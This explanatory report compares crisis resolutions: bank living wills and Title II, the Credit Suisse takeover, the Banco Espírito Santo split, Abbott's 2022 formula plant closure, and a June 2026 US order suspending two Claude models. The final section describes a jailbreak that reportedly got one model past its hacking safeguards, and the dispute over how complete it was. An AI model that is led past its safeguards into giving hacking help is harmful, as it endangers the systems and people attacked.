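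The money also has to be available to the subsidiary that needs it. In the example, the parent had already lent 120 to the subsidiaries, and the bridge only had to cancel the loans. Foreign regulators like to see funds committed to the local subsidiary in this way. If the funds aren't there, regulators may stop money from leaving their country, which could break up the group. But money committed to a subsidiary in London cannot rescue one in New York, and nobody knows in advance where the loss will occur. Banks therefore commit some of the money early and hold the rest centrally.

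**Critical operations** are services whose sudden loss would harm many people or firms beyond the company itself. The official definition for living wills covers only activities whose failure would threaten US financial stability. Each group identifies its critical operations, the suppliers that support them and the employees they cannot run without. It also plans how to persuade those employees to stay, and names businesses it could sell or wind down. The group has to make these lists before a failure, because the people who know what belongs on them may be the first to leave.

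**Service contracts inside the group.** One subsidiary often provides computing, payroll or office space to the others, sometimes under informal arrangements that work only while they all have the same owner. The eight groups have replaced these with formal contracts on ordinary commercial terms. Their key service contracts, both between subsidiaries and with outside suppliers, prevent either side from canceling because of a resolution. Some can also be transferred to a buyer. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommend that subsidiaries providing critical services hold enough money to operate for six months without help from the parent.

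**Stays on derivatives.** A stay is a temporary ban on canceling a contract. Title II has the same one-business-day stay that gave the FDIC until Monday to move Silicon Valley Bank's derivatives. In a giant group, though, the subsidiaries hold most of the derivatives, and the parent often guarantees them. Many contracts used to let the other side cancel if the parent failed, even if the subsidiary was still paying on time. Thousands of cancellations at once could force sales of assets at very low prices and spread the trouble to other firms.

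Title II prevents these cancellations as long as the FDIC moves the guarantees to the bridge within one business day or otherwise protects the other party to the contract. A foreign court might not apply an American law, so in 2017 American regulators required the banks to write the same limits on cancellation into their contracts. Most did so by adopting standard terms from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body.

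Foreign authorities also need to prepare, so each giant bank has a group of regulators from the main countries involved who meet regularly to discuss its plan and practice their parts. The FDIC still cannot force a foreign regulator to leave a local subsidiary open.

### Credit Suisse, 2023: a plan that nobody used

The American authorities have never used Title II. The three large banks that failed in 2023 went through the older process for insured banks, which the FDIC prefers for regional banks with simple structures. When the FDIC published its 2024 report, its chairman at the time, Martin Gruenberg, admitted that until it had resolved a giant bank successfully, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Politicians might also choose not to use Title II. Freshfields' *FDIC Releases Report Describing How It Would Resolve a U.S. GSIB* (2024) points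 out that the decision would be political, because it requires the Treasury Secretary's involvement and consultation with the President.

The plan came closest to being tested in Switzerland, nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed. Credit Suisse was one of the country's two global banks. According to FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, years of scandals and management errors had destroyed its clients' confidence, although it still met the legal requirements for capital and liquidity. Withdrawals in mid-March 2023 brought it close to insolvency. On Sunday, March 19, the government announced that UBS, the other global bank, would take it over.

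The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), a report for the Swiss finance ministry, describes three options the authorities had that weekend. They could carry out the resolution plan they had prepared, nationalize the bank, or support a merger. All three needed emergency legislation and very large loans from the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, with the government guaranteeing part of the loans. For the merger, the central bank offered credit of up to 250 billion Swiss francs. The government guaranteed 100 billion of it, and separately agreed to cover up to 9 billion of UBS's losses on certain Credit Suisse assets. UBS gave up the guarantees in August, and the government made about 200 million francs in profit from them.

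The resolution plan also used a single point of entry, but without a bridge. FINMA would have removed the managers, wiped out the shareholders, and turned the parent's special bonds into shares while the company stayed open. Specialists call this an open-bank bail-in, and most large European banks plan for it too. Converting those bonds and writing off a riskier class would have added about 73 billion francs to the bank's capital. In the merger, only the riskier bonds, worth about 16 billion, were written off. The other bondholders kept their 57 billion in claims, and shareholders did not lose everything, which surprised many observers.

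#### The Swiss authorities' reasons

The main reason was fear of a wider crisis. Thomas Jordan, then head of the central bank, said a resolution in such nervous markets could have triggered a global financial crisis. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter also warned of serious economic damage in Switzerland and abroad. Wiping out 57 billion francs of bonds could have led investors to sell similar bonds from other banks, making it harder for those banks to raise money.

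US securities law was also a problem. Some of the bondholders were American, and giving them shares would have counted as issuing securities. The bank would have had to register the shares with the SEC, which takes far longer than a weekend, or qualify for an exemption, which the SEC does not usually confirm in advance. FINMA had worked with the SEC and was reasonably confident that the bank would qualify, but no global bank had done this before, and a court might have disagreed.

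Finally, the plan might not have brought customers back. Credit Suisse had lost customers' trust before it ran out of capital, and more capital would not necessarily have helped. Urban Angehrn, FINMA's chief executive, said a resolution would have further damaged the bank's reputation, and he doubted that confidence would have returned quickly. The authorities judged the takeover by UBS faster and less risky.

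#### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the plan say it was workable even though the authorities preferred another solution. A review by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central bankers, regulators and finance officials, concluded that the Swiss had "an executable alternative" (FSB, 2023). FINMA (2024) also described resolution as prepared and viable, but repeated that the merger carried fewer risks. Swissinfo quotes Angehrn as saying that the plans gave the authorities options that had not existed ten years earlier.

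The Expert Group on Banking Stability provides the strongest support for the plan. FINMA had prepared the resolution for months with the foreign regulators concerned, who told the group they would have recognized and supported it. Most of the people the group interviewed thought the risks could be overcome, and they saw considerably less danger to markets than Jordan and Keller-Sutter did. The 73 billion francs of new capital would have left room for large mistakes. The group still thought a more pessimistic view was justifiable.

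The evidence shows that the plan was ready, but not that customers would have stayed, which the plan depended on. Credit Suisse's good marks do not settle this either. A FINMA report in April 2023 showed that the bank had earned full marks for its resolution planning just months before its rescue (Al Arabiya English, *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says*, 2023). Later that year FINMA admitted that some measures in the bank's separate recovery plan, meant to save the bank without a resolution, had proved impossible to carry out as intended. It promised to prepare for faster bank runs.

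Several people told the Expert Group on Banking Stability that the episode had also made certain foreign regulators less sure that Switzerland would carry out a planned resolution of UBS. An untested plan will usually look riskier than a sale to a willing buyer, so the authorities may keep choosing the sale and never learn whether the plan works.

That choice will not be available next time, because Switzerland has no other bank large enough to take over UBS. The expert group recommended that FINMA prepare for several scenarios, including a bridge bank on the American model. With a bridge, the authorities would not have to finish turning bonds into shares over a weekend. In the Credit Suisse case, the extra time might have let them reduce the legal risks or arrange a sale during the resolution.

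UBS has also had to revise its own emergency plan, which covers only services essential within Switzerland. In October 2024 FINMA suspended its assessment of that plan for the year and told the bank to rework, among other things, how its Swiss company would get cash if the plan were used.

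## Banco Espírito Santo, 2014: sorting one bank into two

Single point of entry keeps a failed group's good and bad businesses together. Portugal's central bank, Banco de Portugal, separated them when it split up Banco Espírito Santo (BES), the country's third-largest bank. On Sunday, August 3, 2014, it moved most of BES into a new bridge bank called Novo Banco ("New Bank") and left the exposures that had ruined BES in the old company. The central bank sorted BES in one weekend but kept making corrections for 16 months, and investors fought them in court for years.

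### A bank with one weekend left

The founding Espírito Santo family also controlled a group of other companies, and BES had lent heavily to them. On July 30 BES reported a loss of €3.6 billion for the first half of the year. In the minutes of its decision to split the bank, Banco de Portugal (2014) attributed about €1.5 billion of unexpected losses mainly to the outgoing managers, who had kept damaging the bank after their replacement was announced. The central bank had ordered BES not to increase its exposure to the family's companies, and the managers had ignored the order.

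The loss left BES with core capital of 5.1% of its risk-weighted assets, below the required 7%, and on July 31 the bank admitted that it could not raise more in time. It was also running out of cash, and by Friday, August 1, it was relying on about €3.5 billion of emergency loans. That day the European Central Bank decided to cut BES off from its regular lending and ordered it to repay about €10 billion by the end of Monday.

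BES held about 11.5% of the deposits of people and companies in Portugal and had made 19% of the loans to companies, so Banco de Portugal did not want to liquidate it. No buyer was ready. The central bank also ruled out putting public money into BES itself, because that would have taken too long and left the bank tied to the family's companies.

### The sorting rule

Five members of the central bank's board met at eight on Sunday evening. Citing urgency, they approved the transfer list without hearing from anyone whose money was at stake. Everything BES owned or owed went to Novo Banco unless the list excluded it.

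| | Went to Novo Banco | Stayed in BES |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Nearly all loans, securities, property and licenses | Most claims on the family's companies; shares in banks in Angola, Miami and Libya; BES's own shares; €10 million in cash |
| Debts | Deposits, senior bonds, money owed to suppliers | Subordinated bonds; debts to the family's companies, large shareholders, directors and auditors; liabilities from fraud or from selling the family companies' debt to customers |
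| People | All employees | A new board to manage what remained |

Some of the exceptions came from the banking law. It did not allow a bridge bank to take over debts owed to anyone who had held 2% or more of the failed bank's shares in the previous two years, or to anyone acting on such a shareholder's behalf. This rule was meant to make the owners bear losses before other creditors.

The rule depended on who the other party was, so the board could apply it over a weekend without judging whether each of BES's loans would be repaid. But ordinary bad loans, such as those to builders or small firms, also moved to Novo Banco. The central bank allowed for them by reducing the values in BES's books. Together, the exclusions and reductions took about €4.4 billion off assets of €64 billion.

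From these figures it calculated that Novo Banco needed €4.9 billion of capital. (The American bridge bank for Silicon Valley Bank needed none.) The Resolution Fund, which Portuguese banks pay into, borrowed from the government and from banks to provide the money, and became Novo Banco's only owner.

The plan relied on BES's own unaudited figures, as the European Commission noted when it approved it. The accounting firm PwC had 120 days to check them. In the meantime, the central bank's governor told the public that the new bank was "duly capitalised and clean of problem assets" (Costa (2014), in *The application of a resolution measure to Banco Espírito Santo*). The claim about capital depended on the unverified figures, and the new bank was clean only of assets tied to the family's companies and the other named exceptions.

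### The Oak Finance loan

By August 11, Banco de Portugal had issued a second decision clarifying and adjusting the list. A larger dispute followed over a loan of about $835 million that BES had received a month before it failed. Oak Finance, a Luxembourg company, made the loan, and Goldman Sachs arranged it.

In mid-August Goldman Sachs, the central bank and Novo Banco exchanged messages stating that the loan had moved to Novo Banco, according to Hamblen (2015) in *Goldman Sachs v Novo Banco*, the first English judgment on the dispute. But an internal central bank memo of December 22, described in the UK Supreme Court's *Goldman Sachs International v Novo Banco SA* (2018), suggested that Oak had lent the money on behalf of Goldman Sachs, and that Goldman Sachs held more than 2% of BES. If both were true, the law had forbidden the transfer.

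The board ruled the same day that the loan had never left BES. The ruling concerned what had happened on August 3, so strictly speaking it did not move the loan back. This made little difference to the lenders, who were not paid when a first repayment of about $53 million fell due a week later.

Goldman Sachs replied that it had only arranged the loan and did not hold more than 2% of BES. In February 2015 the central bank rejected both points, but accepted that a court would have to settle any remaining doubt. Later that month Oak passed its rights to Goldman Sachs and a group of investors that included New Zealand's public pension fund. They sued Novo Banco in London, because the loan contract specified English law and courts. Goldman Sachs claimed about $222 million and the others about $613 million.

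Hamblen ruled in their favor on the preliminary question of whether the English courts could hear the case. He concluded that the August decision had transferred the loan to Novo Banco, making it a party to the contract. The Court of Appeal reversed his ruling, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal in July 2018. European law treats a bank's reorganization as a single process under the law of its home country, so an English court could not accept the August decision and ignore the December one, which was binding in Portugal unless a Portuguese court set it aside.

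The English courts therefore never decided whether Goldman Sachs was the real lender or how many shares it had held. A challenge in Portugal's administrative courts was still pending when the Supreme Court ruled. By then, the lenders had argued for more than three years, mainly about which country's courts could decide who owed them the money.

### Senior bonds go back to the old bank

The second correction came from a valuation mistake. PwC's audit found that the assets Novo Banco had received were worth less than even their reduced values. After the audit, Novo Banco wrote off another €699 million in its 2014 accounts and €270 million in the first half of 2015 for problems that dated from before the split. Under Portuguese law, a bridge bank's debts may not exceed the value of the assets it receives, and the Resolution Fund may not directly absorb the failed bank's losses. Banco de Portugal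 (2015) concluded that it had moved too many debts to Novo Banco.

On December 29, 2015, the central bank returned five issues of senior bonds to BES. Their face value was €1.94 billion, according to the CDS Determinations Committees' *Novo Banco S.A* (2016). This time the central bank used its power to move items back. The banking law allowed it to transfer assets and debts in either direction at any time, as the August 2014 decision had repeated, until Novo Banco was sold or BES lost its license. European law allows such a return only if the original transfer document expressly reserved the right, or if the item never met the conditions for transfer.

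The bonds had met every condition in August 2014, but the assets had been misvalued. The central bank made up for the error by choosing creditors to bear the loss. It picked these bonds because BES had sold them to professional investors, in units of €100,000. It argued that imposing the loss on depositors, suppliers or small investors could have damaged Novo Banco's business or the wider banking system.

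That is a sensible reason for the choice, but it left some senior creditors with claims on a functioning bank and others with claims on an insolvent shell. The €2 billion figure is also hard to check. The write-offs after the audit came to €969 million, half the value of the bonds. The central bank expected more in the 2015 accounts, but its decision does not show how it arrived at the total.

Large investors including Pimco and BlackRock challenged the decision. Reuters' *British Supreme Court rejects Goldman Sachs appeal vs Novo Banco* (2018) suggested that the Oak ruling could help Portugal resist such claims.

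### The cost of being able to re-sort

Without this power, Portugal would have had to keep a list that five people approved on a Sunday evening from unaudited accounts. The Resolution Fund would probably have had to put in more capital, or Novo Banco might have failed too. The power was most valuable in the first months, when the central bank knew least.

But it also meant that nobody lending to Novo Banco could be sure it would still owe them the money a year later. The bondholders had been creditors of the new bank for 16 months before they became creditors of the old one. Mondaq's *A case of table tennis between the 'good bank' and 'bad bank'*, a legal commentary, took its title from the way the bonds went back and forth.

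The uncertainty spread to contracts unrelated to the original list. Credit derivatives pay out if a named company defaults, and the industry committee that interprets them had to consider which bank the contracts on Novo Banco now referred to. In another English case, an investor, Winterbrook, argued that the unpaid Oak loan put Novo Banco in default on separate notes it had guaranteed (Gatehouse Chambers' *Revisiting Goldman Sachs v Banco Novo [2018] UKSC 34*). In December 2015, the central bank had tried to prevent this kind of chain reaction by stating that the bonds' return gave nobody a new right to cancel a contract or demand early repayment.

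As under Title II in the United States, creditors left in the old bank must do at least as well as they would have in a liquidation, and the Resolution Fund must pay any shortfall. But payment has been slow. Executive Digest's *BES* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the central bank had published draft rules for compensation, with €630 million available from December 1. By November the Fund's departing president, Luís Máximo dos Santos, expected payments to begin in 2027. Alves (2026), in *Fundo de Resolução terá "poupança bruta de juros de 67,8 milhões"*, gives the compensation rate as 31.7%. Máximo dos Santos had also been the first chairman of the old BES after the split, 12 years earlier.

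### How the bridge ended

Novo Banco's bylaws required it to keep its risks low, offer interest rates in line with the market average, and prepare for a sale. The central bank called off the first auction in September 2015 because it considered none of the offers good enough. In December 2016 Novo Banco was still a bridge bank owned by the Resolution Fund, according to its *Base Prospectus* (2016).

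The American private equity firm Lone Star acquired 75% of Novo Banco in 2017 by putting €1 billion into the bank, according to The Portugal Post's *Novo Banco Completes €6.7 Billion Sale to French BPCE Group*, so the Fund received nothing for the shares it gave up. The Fund also had to sign a "contingent capital agreement", which let Novo Banco ask it for money if losses on certain old assets pushed the bank's core capital ratio below 12%. Novo Banco did so every year until 2022, when the ratio was 13.1%, according to a report by the Fund (Fundo de Resolução in Portuguese). The agreement ended in 2024.

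This agreement was another way of dealing with assets that had been put in the wrong bank. The Fund left the doubtful assets in Novo Banco instead of sending them back to BES, and paid for much of the loss. That spared Novo Banco's creditors and moved the cost to the Fund, and through it to the government and the banks that had lent the Fund money.

On April 30, 2026, the French group BPCE bought all of Novo Banco for €6.7 billion. Lusa's *Novo Banco sale finalised for €6.7B* (2026) reports that Lone Star received about €5 billion, five times what it had put in. The government and the Fund received €1.67 billion for their 25%, and with earlier dividends they have recovered about €2 billion.

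The total public cost before these receipts was about €8.3 billion, according to Portugal's public finance watchdog, as reported by Ribeiro in *Conselho das Finanças. BES ainda pode custar mais 630 milhões de euros*. The original capital accounts for €4.9 billion of it, and later payments for most of the rest. Subtracting the €2 billion in receipts leaves a net cost of roughly €6 billion, before any compensation to old creditors.

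Banco de Portugal has told the Court of Auditors, which examined the rescue, that it kept the use of public money to a minimum. That may be right, since Lone Star's profit became clear only later and a liquidation in 2014 could have cost far more. But the deal gave Lone Star most of the gain from a recovery while the Fund carried much of the risk on the old loans. This suggests that a seller has a weak bargaining position when buyers don't trust the sorting.

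At the end of 2025 the Fund's debts still exceeded its assets by €5.97 billion, even after counting the money from the sale, partly because of Banif, a bank that failed in 2015 (Fundo de Resolução's *Relatório e contas 2025* (2026)). Banks contributed €253 million in 2025, and at that rate they would need more than 23 years to fill the gap. The Fund says it aims for the rescue to have no net effect on public finances in the long run, although its president acknowledged in Fundo de Resolução (2025) that the government bears the cost of having its money tied up for so long. The contributions are also in some legal doubt because the Constitutional Court has ruled that the central bank cannot set them, but Jornal de Negócios' *Financiamento do FdR em 2027 garantido apesar do chumbo do Constitucional* (2026) reported on December 3 that banks will still have to finance the Fund in 2027.

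Novo Banco has 1.7 million customers and about 4,100 employees, and it made a profit of €828 million in 2025, according to BPCE (2026). In November 2026 the rating agency Fitch raised its outlook for the bank to positive because it expects BPCE to include Novo Banco in the group's single-point-of-entry plan (Alves (2026), in *Fitch melhora perspetiva do Novobanco para positiva*). If BPCE failed, Novo Banco would then be one of the subsidiaries that the authorities tried to keep open.

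## Abbott's infant formula plant, 2022: closing a dangerous factory without ending supply

Abbott Laboratories, an American health-care company, closed its infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan, in February 2022 because inspectors had found dangerous bacteria there. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food safety, wanted production to stop until the plant was clean. Abbott was solvent, unlike Silicon Valley Bank, Credit Suisse and Banco Espírito Santo, which were running out of money when the authorities stepped in.

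Formula kept reaching infants without a bridge company because the FDA let patients with no alternative have some of the suspect products, other factories supplied substitutes, and the Sturgis plant restarted in stages. The country still had a severe shortage for months.

### The illnesses and the recall

*Cronobacter sakazakii* is a common bacterium that can cause fatal infections of the blood or brain lining in newborns. It survives the drying that turns liquid formula into powder, so manufacturers have to keep it out of the factory, mainly by keeping equipment dry.

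Four infants in Minnesota, Ohio and Texas fell ill with *Cronobacter* infections between September 2021 and January 2022. All four went to the hospital and two died. Their families reported that the infants had consumed powdered formula from Abbott's Sturgis plant. FDA inspectors arrived on January 31 and found the bacterium in samples from the plant (FDA, 2022). They also found company records showing that Abbott had earlier destroyed product because of the bacterium.

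On February 17 Abbott recalled most of its Similac, Alimentum and EleCare powders from Sturgis and stopped production. It later added to the recall one batch of a formula for infants with kidney problems, which one of the sick infants had been fed. The recall was formally voluntary, although the FDA had recommended it more than once.

The FDA could see that the closure would threaten supply. According to a timeline in the National Academies' *Challenges in Supply, Market Competition, and Regulation of Infant Formula* (2024), on February 16, the day before the recall, the FDA warned other agencies about Abbott's large market share and the plant's importance for specialty formulas. That day it also began discussing with Abbott how to release products to people in dire need.

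### Why one plant mattered so much

Sturgis was Abbott's largest formula plant. Three companies controlled roughly 90% of US formula sales, according to a congressman quoted in News From The States' *FDA chief cites ‘egregiously unsanitary’ conditions at Michigan baby formula plant*. The US imported almost no formula, because foreign manufacturers had to meet American rules on ingredients, labels and inspections before selling there.

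WIC, a federal nutrition program for low-income families, concentrated the market further. Its participants consume more than half of the country's infant formula. Each state's program contracts with one manufacturer, whose brand then tends to dominate the state's stores. The National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024), a chapter of the same report, reports that Abbott held about two-thirds of these contracts in April 2024.

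Supply was even more concentrated for some patients. Sturgis made all of Abbott's metabolic formulas, for people whose bodies cannot process certain nutrients. Some of these patients are older children or adults who depend on the powder for life and cannot simply buy another brand.

Stores began to run out of formula within weeks. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the data firm Datasembly found 2% to 8% of popular formula products out of stock in the first half of 2021, 31% in early April 2022 and about 40% in the last week of April. AgWeb's *Why is There Still an Infant Formula Shortage?* reports that another firm, IRI, put the rate at 10% before the recall and 18% at the end of July, when the rate for powder alone was 27.3%.

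The firms used different methods, so these numbers do not form a single series. The National Academies report that estimates of the peak out-of-stock rate that summer ranged from 18% to 70%, with rates above 90% in several states. An out-of-stock rate also overstates how many infants went without formula, since a parent who can't find one brand may find another.

In a survey of 178 parents, 81% had changed brands or types of formula, and 60% of those who changed brands reported at least one bad effect on their infant, such as stomach trouble. Some parents diluted formula or gave less of it, which can harm an infant. Others bought more than they needed, and one family in five had at least four weeks' supply at home.

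### How supply continued

Transferring the plant to a new owner would not have helped, because the building would still have been contaminated. The authorities instead allowed the use of some formula that might have been unsafe and found formula made at other plants.

The first approach applied to patients who had no substitute formula. Abbott was holding back stored batches of metabolic and other specialty formulas for extra testing. On April 29 the FDA listed 21 of these products and said it did not object to Abbott releasing them immediately to people who urgently needed them to stay alive. Patients or their caregivers had to call Abbott, which weighed each request by the severity of the need and its remaining stock.

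The FDA warned families that these products came from the plant under investigation and that testing could not rule out contamination. It advised them to consult a doctor and watch for symptoms. It reasoned that going without the formula could threaten the lives of some patients with rare diseases, and that for them this danger might outweigh the risk of infection, even though the formula was too dangerous to sell in stores.

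To supply everyone else, the FDA invited foreign manufacturers on May 16 to apply for "enforcement discretion", meaning it would not enforce certain rules against a product it had reviewed. It would accept a label that listed nutrients in the wrong order, but not a formula with too little of a required nutrient. Manufacturers normally have to submit information at least 90 days before selling a new formula (Congressional Research Service, *Infant Formula Shortage*, 2022). The FDA eventually approved 22 ordinary formulas from eight companies and seven specialty formulas from six. The White House organized flights to bring formula in, and in July Congress suspended the 17.5% import tariff.

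Monthly imports rose from about 900 metric tons at the end of 2021 to a peak of about 3,000. The increase began months before the tariff change, and most of it came from Ireland, where Abbott owned a plant that was already registered with the FDA and needed no new permission. The relaxed rules therefore probably added more to the variety of formula than to the volume. Parents had to deal with unfamiliar labels and different scoop sizes, and the FDA did not tell them which American product each import could replace.

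Abbott's competitors also raised their output. Reckitt, which makes Enfamil, ran its factories around the clock and by December said it was feeding more than 40% of WIC infants. But under WIC, manufacturers pay states a rebate on the formula covered by their contracts. Reckitt and Nestlé could earn more by sending formula to states with Abbott contracts, where they received the full wholesale price, so their own contract states began to run short. Abbott voluntarily paid the rebates on its rivals' formula in its own states until January 2023, which kept the program affordable there.

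Families could use WIC benefits for other brands only because the Department of Agriculture had waived several program rules. It could do that nationwide only because emergency declarations from the COVID-19 pandemic were still in force.

### The consent decree

On May 16, the day the FDA relaxed its import policy, a federal court in Michigan approved a settlement that set out how Sturgis could reopen. The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that a company agrees to obey without a trial. The Justice Department's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2022) barred Abbott and three of its managers from making powdered formula at Sturgis until they met certain conditions, with fewer conditions for specialty products than for everything else.

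Abbott could resume making specialty formulas first. It had to hire an independent expert with no financial ties to the company apart from consulting and testing work. Working with the expert, Abbott had to clean and dry the equipment, check that it was dry, and test the surroundings for bacteria. The FDA had to receive the expert's report before production began. Abbott talked about restarting after FDA approval, but the decree did not require written approval at this stage. Before shipping each batch, Abbott had to certify to the FDA that it met its specifications.

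The ordinary formulas had to wait for much more:

- the expert had to review the plant's contamination records back to September 2019, inspect the whole site and certify that Abbott had fixed every problem;
- the expert also had to review, and where necessary rewrite, the plans for sanitation, testing and staff training;
- the FDA had to agree to the plans in writing, and the decree stated that its silence would never count as agreement.

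The people with the weakest health would therefore receive the first formula from a plant that had not yet passed its full inspection, which makes sense only because they had the fewest alternatives. The certificates for each batch made up for some of the missing checks, but they relied on tests that can miss a small patch of bacteria in a large quantity of powder.

The decree also required Abbott to destroy the recalled formula within 25 business days. Abbott could keep distributing older, unrecalled powder until 15 business days after specialty production restarted, and then had to destroy the rest. The older powder could serve as a reserve until the new formula was ready.

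Contamination or an FDA order could stop production again. If a test found *Cronobacter* or *Salmonella* in any product, finished or unfinished, Abbott had to stop no later than the end of the current batch, throw that batch away, find the source and tell the FDA within 24 hours. It could not restart without written permission. The FDA could also order the plant to stop making all powders if it concluded from an inspection, a sample or any other information that Abbott was breaking the decree or needed to do more. Abbott could normally object before complying, but if the FDA declared a significant public health concern, the company had to comply at once and contest the order in court later.

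The decree required outside audits every six months at first and then annually, and set penalties of $30,000 a day for violations, up to $5 million a year. Abbott could not ask to end the decree until at least five years after ordinary production resumed. It also could not move production equipment to another factory until the FDA had approved a plan for cleaning the equipment and confirmed that Abbott had followed it.

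Abbott (2022) expected to restart within two weeks of approval, but said the formula would take another six to eight weeks to reach stores. Specialty products were among the first it made. Heavy rain then flooded the plant and closed it again, and it was back in operation by about July 10. Between early June and early July, the share of formula in stock nationally fell from 77% to 70%, according to *Baby formula supply teeters at 70%* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Because new formula took weeks to reach stores, the flood probably caused little of that drop, and production lost in the spring is a more likely cause.

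### Did the plant make the infants sick?

Abbott maintained that nobody had shown a link between its formula and the illnesses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared the genomes of bacteria from two of the four infants with those of bacteria from the plant and found no match. The FDA found no *Cronobacter* in the product samples it took at Sturgis or in the formula it tested in connection with the third illness. The CDC closed its investigation in May with the count still at four cases (*Cronobacter Outbreak Linked to Powdered Infant Formula*, 2022).

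These results weaken the evidence that the plant caused the infections, but they don't rule it out. The CDC had no bacteria to test from the other two infants. The bacterium is often spread unevenly through powder, so a sample can test negative even when the rest of the can is contaminated. The comparison with the plant was also incomplete, because five samples from Sturgis tested positive and each contained a different strain, which suggests that the building held other strains that nobody found. On the other hand, *Cronobacter* can get into a can of formula after a family opens it, so the infants may have been infected at home.

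The government could stop production without settling the question. American law treats food as adulterated if a company makes it in insanitary conditions that might have contaminated it, and the Justice Department's complaint relied on this rule. Abbott agreed to the decree before any witness testified, so no court tested the evidence. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, told Congress that conditions at the plant were "egregiously unsanitary". The Justice Department later opened a criminal investigation, according to Food Safety Magazine's *DOJ Criminally Investigates Abbott Nutrition After Fatal Outbreak Linked to Infant Formula*.

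If the Sturgis plant caused the infections, closing it probably saved lives. If it did not, the closure still removed a real hazard, but the shortage was a lot of harm to accept for that benefit. The FDA acted on dangerous conditions without proof that they had caused harm. That is a reasonable standard for newborns' food, and it makes a plan for replacing the supply even more important.

### What the official reviews found

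The FDA had acted slowly and had not planned for the shortage. *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved*, an audit by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, HHS, found that the agency took more than 15 months to deal with a whistleblower's February 2021 complaint about Sturgis. CBS News reported that an employee had archived the emailed complaint by mistake. A second complaint, in October 2021, took nearly four months to reach senior leaders. The FDA began its inspection 102 days after receiving that complaint, partly because of a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant.

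The audit also found that the FDA lacked adequate procedures for using its power to order a formula recall. By July 2026 the agency had dealt with eight of the auditors' nine recommendations, but the one on recall procedures was still open.

In September 2022 the FDA published a review of its own response, based on interviews with 61 employees (FDA, 2022). The agency acknowledged that officials do not consider possible shortages in a normal food safety case. At Sturgis they had to weigh the risk of contamination against the risk of hunger without an established method, and the FDA suggested that it might need a decision matrix for such cases. It also found that no federal agency had the authority, expertise or resources to manage shortages of critical foods.

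The timing of the response supports that finding. The FDA warned its partners about the supply problem on February 16 but did not relax the import rules until 88 days after the recall, when stores were already missing much of their usual stock. The government flights began after that. The National Academies concluded that stronger emergency plans would have allowed faster action. An inspector who already knew which foreign formulas were acceptable could have let them in during the week of the recall.

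Congress has since filled some of the gaps. The Department of Agriculture now has permanent power to waive WIC rules in a supply emergency, and a manufacturer that recalls its formula must pay the rebates on rival brands, as Abbott did voluntarily. Manufacturers must warn the FDA within five business days of a serious interruption and keep plans for replacing lost production. Another rule, which requires a company whose recall affects more than 10% of national production to plan how to make up the shortfall, was due to expire on September 30, 2026.

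In January 2025 the FDA reported only minor disruptions since the crisis and gave much of the credit to its earlier planning (*The U.S. Food and Drug Administration’s Long-Term National Strategy*, 2025). The agency still had very little power to monitor supply and relied on manufacturers to volunteer their production figures. It suggested that companies consider whether they depend too heavily on a single factory or production line, especially for specialty formulas.

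## The June 2026 order against two Claude models and the AI Kill Switch bill

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two finished AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but left Anthropic free to build new ones. This was nearly the reverse of the FDA's approach to Abbott's Sturgis plant, where the agency wanted production stopped and then tried to keep formula reaching the families who needed it. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer without warning. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's older models kept running throughout.

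In July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the federal government a regular procedure for stopping an AI model in an emergency. One clause concerns moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model, a small part of what a bridge company would do.

### What the order covered

Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had filters meant to block help with hacking, among other things. Mythos 5 lacked some of these filters, and Anthropic offered it to fewer customers.

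Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, so in principle American customers could have kept their access.

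Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time," according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Many requests to an AI model come from another company's software, and the person who caused the request may be several steps away. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could apply to internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passed text or code to the two models. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day.

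The department used export controls, which limit what technology may leave the country. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. These controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are a poor fit for a service with hundreds of millions of users whose nationality the seller doesn't know. The order was narrow, but the company had no way to comply narrowly, so the result was a complete shutdown.

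### The dispute over the reason

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one for Fable 5, according to Roll Call. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a complete bypass would have given the public access to the more dangerous version.

The central question is whether the bypass was that complete. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic, by contrast, said the technique consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models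 could find without any bypass. It also distinguished a narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would defeat the safeguards very broadly, and said that no tester had found a universal one in thousands of hours of trying.

Anthropic argued that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer. This is a strong argument against the standard, but it doesn't settle the facts of the case. Anthropic had an obvious interest in how those facts were judged, and the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

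### How the models came back

| Date (2026) | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Order arrives | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
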